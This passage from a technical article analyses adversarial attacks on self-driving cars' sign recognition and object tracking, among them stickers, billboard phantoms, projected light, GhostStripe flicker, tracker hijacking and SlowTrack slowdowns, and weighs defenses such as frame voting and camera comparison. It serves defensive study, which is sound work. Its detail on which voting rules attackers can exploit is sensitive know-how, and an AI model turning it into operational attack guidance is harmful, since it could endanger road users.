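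These figures may not carry over directly to cars. The version of PercepGuard in this test used only boxes, without the speed data that had helped so much in the simulator. Xie and colleagues had to retrain one part of VOGUES, because its developers had not released that part, and adapt the rest to track one object instead of many. An umbrella also hides most of the person, which gives the attacker far more surface than a few stickers on a car would.

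For signs, that last difference is reversed. A full poster covers the whole face of a sign, and the attacker controls the entire surface of a printed phantom. The motion check is also easier to pass at the roadside than in the air, because the board stands still and its track looks right with no effort from the attacker.

(The same study tested a defense called VisionGuard, which monitors the vehicle's own movements and has nothing to do with the brightening method. It failed too, since the drone approached as smoothly as it would have followed a real person.)

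### Evidence the sticker cannot reach

A second camera in the same car sees the same sticker at the same moment, from nearly the same place. If the cameras sit 1 m apart and the sign is 3 m to the side of the nearer one, their viewing angles differ by about 1 degree at 50 m and 5 degrees at 10 m. Patterns that work over a wide range of angles would fool both cameras. Comparing the two cameras' images is more useful against attacks that affect only one lens, such as a light shone into it.

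Two cameras are better at revealing an altered sign if their focal lengths differ. A telephoto lens with three times the focal length shows the sign at a size it would reach in the ordinary camera's image only after the car had covered two thirds of the remaining distance. Lu, Sibai and Fabry's printed pattern hid a stop sign at far and medium range but failed up close, so a detector could find a sign like that in the telephoto image and miss it in the ordinary one while the car still had room to brake. An attacker might nest a small pattern inside a large one to prevent this disagreement.

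A 2024 proposal takes its votes from old Street View images of the same sign. Images taken before an attacker added a sticker do not show it, so the sticker cannot be a shared cause of error among the votes. The American classifier in the VisionGuard* tests read clean stop signs correctly in 93.8% of frames. If its readings of five old photographs were independent and equally accurate, the majority would be right 99.8% of the time, and a mismatch with the current reading would strongly suggest that something had changed.

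A mismatch with old pictures may have a legitimate cause. Road authorities move signs, lower limits and put up temporary signs at roadworks, and in each case a vote that includes the old pictures rejects a correct new reading. A car that relied on the archive would drive through a new 30 km/h zone at 50. It would be safer to use old images to warn of a missing stop sign or a sudden rise in the limit, but never to cancel a stricter sign. The car would then still accept a phantom stop sign. The method also needs an accurate position and enough photographs of that spot, and a sticker that stays up until the camera car next passes becomes part of the archive.

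## Can an attacker exploit the tracker or the voting window?

A vote across frames depends on a tracker to assign readings to the right sign and a rule to decide which readings count. An attacker can target either one. Three manipulated frames can make a tracker lose a vehicle it has already confirmed, and a rule that counts only five readings out of a hundred lets an attack succeed even if it works for only a small part of the approach to the sign.

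### How a few false boxes drag a track away

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes tracker hijacking, an attack that exploits the step in which a tracker matches its predicted boxes to new detections. (This is a different Jia from the designer of the sign pattern in earlier sections.) The attack makes the detector miss the real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still matches the existing track, so the Kalman filter estimates that the object is moving sideways.

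Suppose a box is 60 pixels wide and the tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3.

1. The false box appears 20 pixels to the left. It overlaps the expected position by 40/80 = 0.5, so the tracker accepts it.
2. If the filter fully adopts the shift, it expects another 20 pixels of movement in the next frame.
3. The attack stops, and the detector finds the real box again. It is now 40 pixels from the prediction and overlaps it by only 20/100 = 0.2, so the tracker rejects the match.

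Two errors continue after the attack ends. The old track keeps drifting until it reaches the tracker's limit on missed frames, and the tracker treats the real object as new until it has confirmed it again. Jia and colleagues mainly used settings recommended for 30 frames a second, which confirm an object after 6 frames and drop it after 60 missed frames. At that frame rate, a false vehicle could drift into the car's path for up to two seconds, and the real one would be missing for 0.2 seconds.

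The attack was tested digitally on 20 dashcam clips. In ten, the goal was to drag a parked vehicle's track into the road, and in the other ten, to drag the track of a vehicle ahead off the road. An attack counted as successful if the vehicle's real bounding box no longer matched any existing track afterwards. Success took two to three consecutive frames on average, and attacks on three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Attacks on a single frame succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on how much noise the tracker's filter expected in the detections.

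An attack that only erased the detection box succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted as long as the tracker's memory, which was 60 frames. Jia and colleagues calculate from this that the attack must succeed in over 98% of frames, but that rate would still be too low. If frames were independent, an attack that worked in 98.3% of them would hide the object for a given 60 frames in a row only 36% of the time.

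Hijacking a track has less advantage over hiding the object when the tracker's memory is short. Apollo drops a track after six missed frames, so hiding an object for 0.3 seconds has a similar effect.

### What changes when the object is a road sign

None of the clips included an attack on a sign. A sign's smaller size should make little difference, because the shift the tracker accepts and the drift needed to lose the object both scale with the size of the box. Signs also resemble the parked vehicles, which took fewer frames to hijack than the moving ones. Signs and parked vehicles both slide towards the edge of the image as the car approaches, so dragging the track towards the centre reverses its motion.

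A printed sticker is poorly suited to the attack, however, because its pattern stays the same from frame to frame. Jia and colleagues computed a separate alteration for each frame. The first moves the box, and the later ones only need to erase it. If a sticker kept the box shifted by a constant amount, the track would settle on the shifted box instead of drifting away. A screen or projector could change its pattern at the right moment, but the researchers left physical versions of the attack to future work.

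An attack on a sign's track also does less direct harm than one on a vehicle's track. The car uses another vehicle's track to predict that vehicle's path, so a false velocity can cause an emergency stop or a collision. For a sign, the car mainly needs the type and position. Confirming a stop sign again takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 m. A car with spatial memory that has already stored the sign would probably keep it.

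The larger risk is that a hijack makes the real sign lose its earlier votes. The recogniser that Mishra and colleagues built stores labels and a lock separately for each track. After a hijack, the real sign gets a new track with no labels, while the earlier "stop" readings stay with the old one. A vote meant to cover the whole approach then counts only the readings made after the hijack. This is an inference from the design, and nobody appears to have tested it on signs.

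### Which readings decide?

The rule for conflicting readings determines where along the road an attack has to work. The car in the earlier example records 120 frames as it travels from 100 m to 10 m from a stop sign at 54 km/h. One hypothetical sticker makes the classifier read "speed limit" in the 67 frames beyond 50 m, and another does so in the last 20 frames, within 25 m. The classifier reads "stop" in all other frames.

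| Rule | Sticker that works far away | Sticker that works close up |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the first label that wins three of five frames | Wrong for the whole approach | Right for the whole approach |
| Follow the majority of the latest five frames | Wrong until about 48 m, then right | Right until about 23 m, then wrong |
| Take the majority of all frames so far | Wrong for the whole approach | Right for the whole approach |

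With a permanent lock, the attacker needs only three of the first five readings, about 3 m of road. If later readings override earlier ones, the attacker needs the last readings before the car acts, which for a stop sign are those just before the braking point. At 54 km/h, with hard braking and a processing delay of 0.1 seconds, that point is 20 m from the sign. The close-range sticker changes the label at 23 m, 3 m before the braking point. Within 20 m, a new reading matters only if it can make the car release the brakes.

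Few systems have a documented rule for this conflict. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggest that readings near the sign may matter more because newer results may overwrite older ones, but they cite no system that works this way for signs. They describe how Apollo handles traffic lights. It decides over a 1.5-second window and gives the telephoto camera priority over the wide-angle one.

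| System | What it does with conflicting readings | Readings an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser by Mishra and colleagues | Locks a label, then replaces it only if another has enough votes and higher confidence | Early ones, or later ones with high confidence |
| Auriga model car | Uses a strict majority of the last five | The latest before the car acts |
| Apollo, traffic lights only | Decides over 1.5 seconds, telephoto camera first | Those from about 20 m of road at 30 mph |
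| Three production cars with spatial memory | Keep a detected sign until they have passed it; response to a change of label unknown | Unknown |

The test that revealed spatial memory hid a stop sign but did not replace it with another sign. Showing a car a stop sign for one second and then a speed limit sign in the same place would show which reading it keeps. Until someone runs this test, an attacker who wants to change a sign's label on a production car has to fool both the far and near views, or guess which one determines the label.

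### Signs that appear for a fraction of a second

A screen or projector lets the attacker choose when a pattern appears. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. False signs on a billboard and from a projector also triggered notifications on a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers.

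Vumetric's news summary *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that phantom images reliably fooled the Tesla when shown for 0.42 seconds and the Mobileye when shown for an eighth of a second. Both figures for the Tesla could be right if the shorter display worked only some of the time.

At 20 frames a second, a phantom shown for 125 milliseconds appears in two or three frames, and one shown for 0.42 seconds appears in eight or nine. A rule that requires four detections in a row would stop the short phantom but not the long one. At 30 frames a second, the short phantom can appear in four frames and pass the same rule, so a designer should set the minimum in seconds, not frames.

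A half-second minimum would stop both phantoms, but a car at 30 mph would travel 6.7 m in that time. In the earlier example, a car that detects a stop sign from 25 m can travel 8.7 m before it has to brake hard. With a one-second minimum, the car would travel 13.4 m, so it would need to detect the sign from about 30 m. The attacker's obvious response to either rule is to leave the phantom on for longer, which gives drivers more time to notice it.

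Nassi and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't depend on duration. Four small networks assess whether an object's light, context, surface and depth look real. In their tests, the combined system caught 99.4% of phantoms without raising a false alarm. It offers little protection against a sticker on a real sign, because the sign's surface, depth and surroundings are real.

### Light that stays on for the whole approach

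In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected a pattern onto a real stop sign to hide the sign from detectors or make classifiers misread it. The attacker can switch the projection on for one car and off for the next, and it leaves nothing on the sign. The team computed each pattern over many simulated sizes, angles and levels of brightness. The projection stays on for the car's whole approach, so "short-lived" in the paper's full title refers to the attacker's ability to switch it on and off.

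For the road test, a car drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, and a phone filmed from 18 m to about 7 m away. The attack succeeded in every frame against two classifiers and in over 77% of frames against two detectors. Driving that stretch takes 2.6 to 4 seconds, far longer than any practical minimum duration. At 30 mph, however, a car has to start braking at about 16 m, so the test covers only the last 2 m before that point. The team did not test a tracker or a vote.

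Bright surroundings weaken the projection. In the indoor tests, its success rate against one classifier fell from 99.96% at 120 lux to 12.79% at 600 lux. The light on the sign in the road test was similar to the 120 lux condition. The best defense in the study, training that classifier on altered images, worked on single frames. It cut the attack's success at 120 lux to about 20% and lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by 0.39 percentage points.

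GhostStripe, a 2024 attack by Guo and colleagues, uses a light that flickers too fast for people to notice. Most car cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker colours some rows differently and produces stripes across the sign. Without careful timing, the stripes drift from frame to frame and the label keeps changing, so GhostStripe matches the flicker to the camera's frame rate and adjusts it as the sign grows in the image. A simpler version keeps the stripes stable but doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong label the sign gets. A targeted version allows this but needs a sensor on the victim's car.

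The team drove past an altered stop sign outdoors at around 10 km/h. The table gives averages over the drives, and its last column shows the label that would win if those averages held within one approach.

| Version | Frames misread | Most common wrong label, or the target | Frames read correctly | Most common label overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% | 45.5% | Stop |
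| Targeted, not adjusted for the car's movement | 48.2% | 35.3% | 51.8% | Stop |
| GhostStripe, untargeted | 81.5% | about 50% | 18.5% | Wrong label |
| GhostStripe, targeted | at least 89.5% | 83.2% | at most 10.5% | Wrong label |

The earlier method causes mistakes in more than half of the frames but doesn't change the result of the vote, because its mistakes are spread over many labels. An attacker can defeat the vote by keeping the wrong label the same across frames. In its most successful drives, GhostStripe produced the same wrong label in over 94% of frames without targeting and over 97% with it.

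The targeted version of GhostStripe produced the intended label in over 80% of frames within 25 m of the sign, compared with 46.7% when the camera first detected the sign. If frames were independent, the intended label would win a five-frame majority vote about 94% of the time within 25 m and 44% of the time at first detection. GhostStripe is therefore a greater threat to a car that follows its latest readings than to one that keeps its first.

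Guo and colleagues tuned the light to one camera, and they expect the attack usually to fail against a camera with different specifications. A car could detect the attack by comparing its telephoto and wide-angle cameras, but it might ignore the disagreement if it gives one camera priority. A long exposure also blurs the stripes. In the laboratory, the targeted attack failed at every distance when the exposure was 1/250 of a second.

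### What a minimum duration stops

The table applies a rule that a sign must be detected for half a second without a break.

| Attack | Time in effect | Result of the half-second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign flashed on a billboard | 0.125 or 0.42 seconds | Stops the attack |
| The same phantom left on for a second | 1 second | No protection |
| Projection that hides a stop sign | 2.6 to 4 seconds in the road test | Makes hiding easier |
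| GhostStripe | About 8 seconds at 10 km/h | No protection |
| Tracker hijacking | 2 to 3 frames | Lengthens the gap until the sign returns |

Requiring consecutive detections makes it easier to hide a sign because a single missed frame restarts the count. Suppose a weak attack hides a sign in a random 20% of frames, and the car has 12 frames before it must brake. If the tracker requires four detections in a row, it confirms the sign in time in 89% of approaches. If it requires ten in a row, the figure falls to 15%. Requiring detections in any ten of the 12 frames raises it to 56% and still blocks the 0.42-second phantom, which fills at most nine frames.

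### Slowing the tracker down

An attacker can also delay the reading without changing it. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) alters video so that the detector reports many false objects. Detectors limit how many boxes they output per frame, which limits how far such an attack can slow them. But the tracker keeps every lost object for a number of frames in case it reappears. SlowTrack makes groups of false objects appear in different parts of the image in turn, and brings each group back just before the tracker would delete it. The tracker then has to compare every new box with a growing list of old ones.

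On one graphics card, the attack raised the processing time of a SORT tracker with a YOLOv5 detector to 1,082 milliseconds per frame. The normal time was about 21 milliseconds, calculated from the reported slowdown. The stronger of two attacks aimed only at the detector raised the time to 411 milliseconds.

At 30 mph, a car travels 14.5 m during a delay of 1.08 seconds. A car that detects a stop sign from 25 m away has only 10 m to spare for waiting and processing, even if it brakes hard. The delay also slows the vote if the system processes one frame at a time. Four consecutive detections would then take 4.3 seconds, during which the car would travel 58 m, compared with 2.7 m at 20 frames a second.

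Ma and colleagues then added the measured delays to Apollo in a driving simulator and tested two scenarios, one with another vehicle changing lanes and one at a junction with stop signs. In the detailed results, SlowTrack caused a crash in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the two detector attacks. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for SlowTrack, 70%. They counted crashes with other vehicles, so the result doesn't show how often the car would miss a stop sign.

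The attacker needs access to the detector's internals, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the attack would work on a real road. Changing the detector's thresholds did not remove the effect. Limiting the number of stored tracks would cap the delay, but false objects could then keep a real sign from being tracked.

### Learned trackers and their memory

Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with a neural network that learns what to carry over from earlier frames. Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025) attacked two such trackers in *SEE NO EVIL*. Both follow objects that match a written description. One carries over information only from the previous frame, and the other keeps a memory of eight frames. The attack corrupts that memory, and the corrupted information affects later frames until information from newer frames replaces it.

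The table shows results for one video, in which the trackers had to follow people wearing trousers. The score combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps their identities, and 100 is perfect. An immediate switch means the tracker confused one object with another right after the attack.

| Attacked frames in a row | Score, previous frame only | Score, eight-frame memory | Immediate switches, previous frame only | Immediate switches, eight-frame memory |
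|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50.6 | 59.6 | 47.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 34.5 | 39.9 | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 86.4% | 23.8% |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that memory protects against brief interference but not against persistent interference. The identity switches support the first half, since the tracker with the longer memory made far fewer after one attacked frame. The overall score supports it only weakly, because one attacked frame cost that tracker 30 points, and after two it had almost no lead. After five, both trackers scored about the same, although the longer memory still reduced immediate switches.

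In a separate test with two attacked frames, the score rose from 43.1 with a two-frame memory to 58.0 with an eight-frame memory. The score in the main comparison was 45.5 for what appears to be the same eight-frame setting, so the exact benefit is uncertain. A longer memory also takes more time to process.

These trackers followed people and vehicles in recorded video, and the attacker knew their internals. The results can't show how a driving model that turns video directly into steering and braking would respond to an altered sign. They suggest that memory would help more against a split-second phantom than against a sticker, which is present in every frame. The researchers propose trackers that drop corrupted frames from memory or give them less weight, but with a sticker, the tracker may have no clean frames to use.
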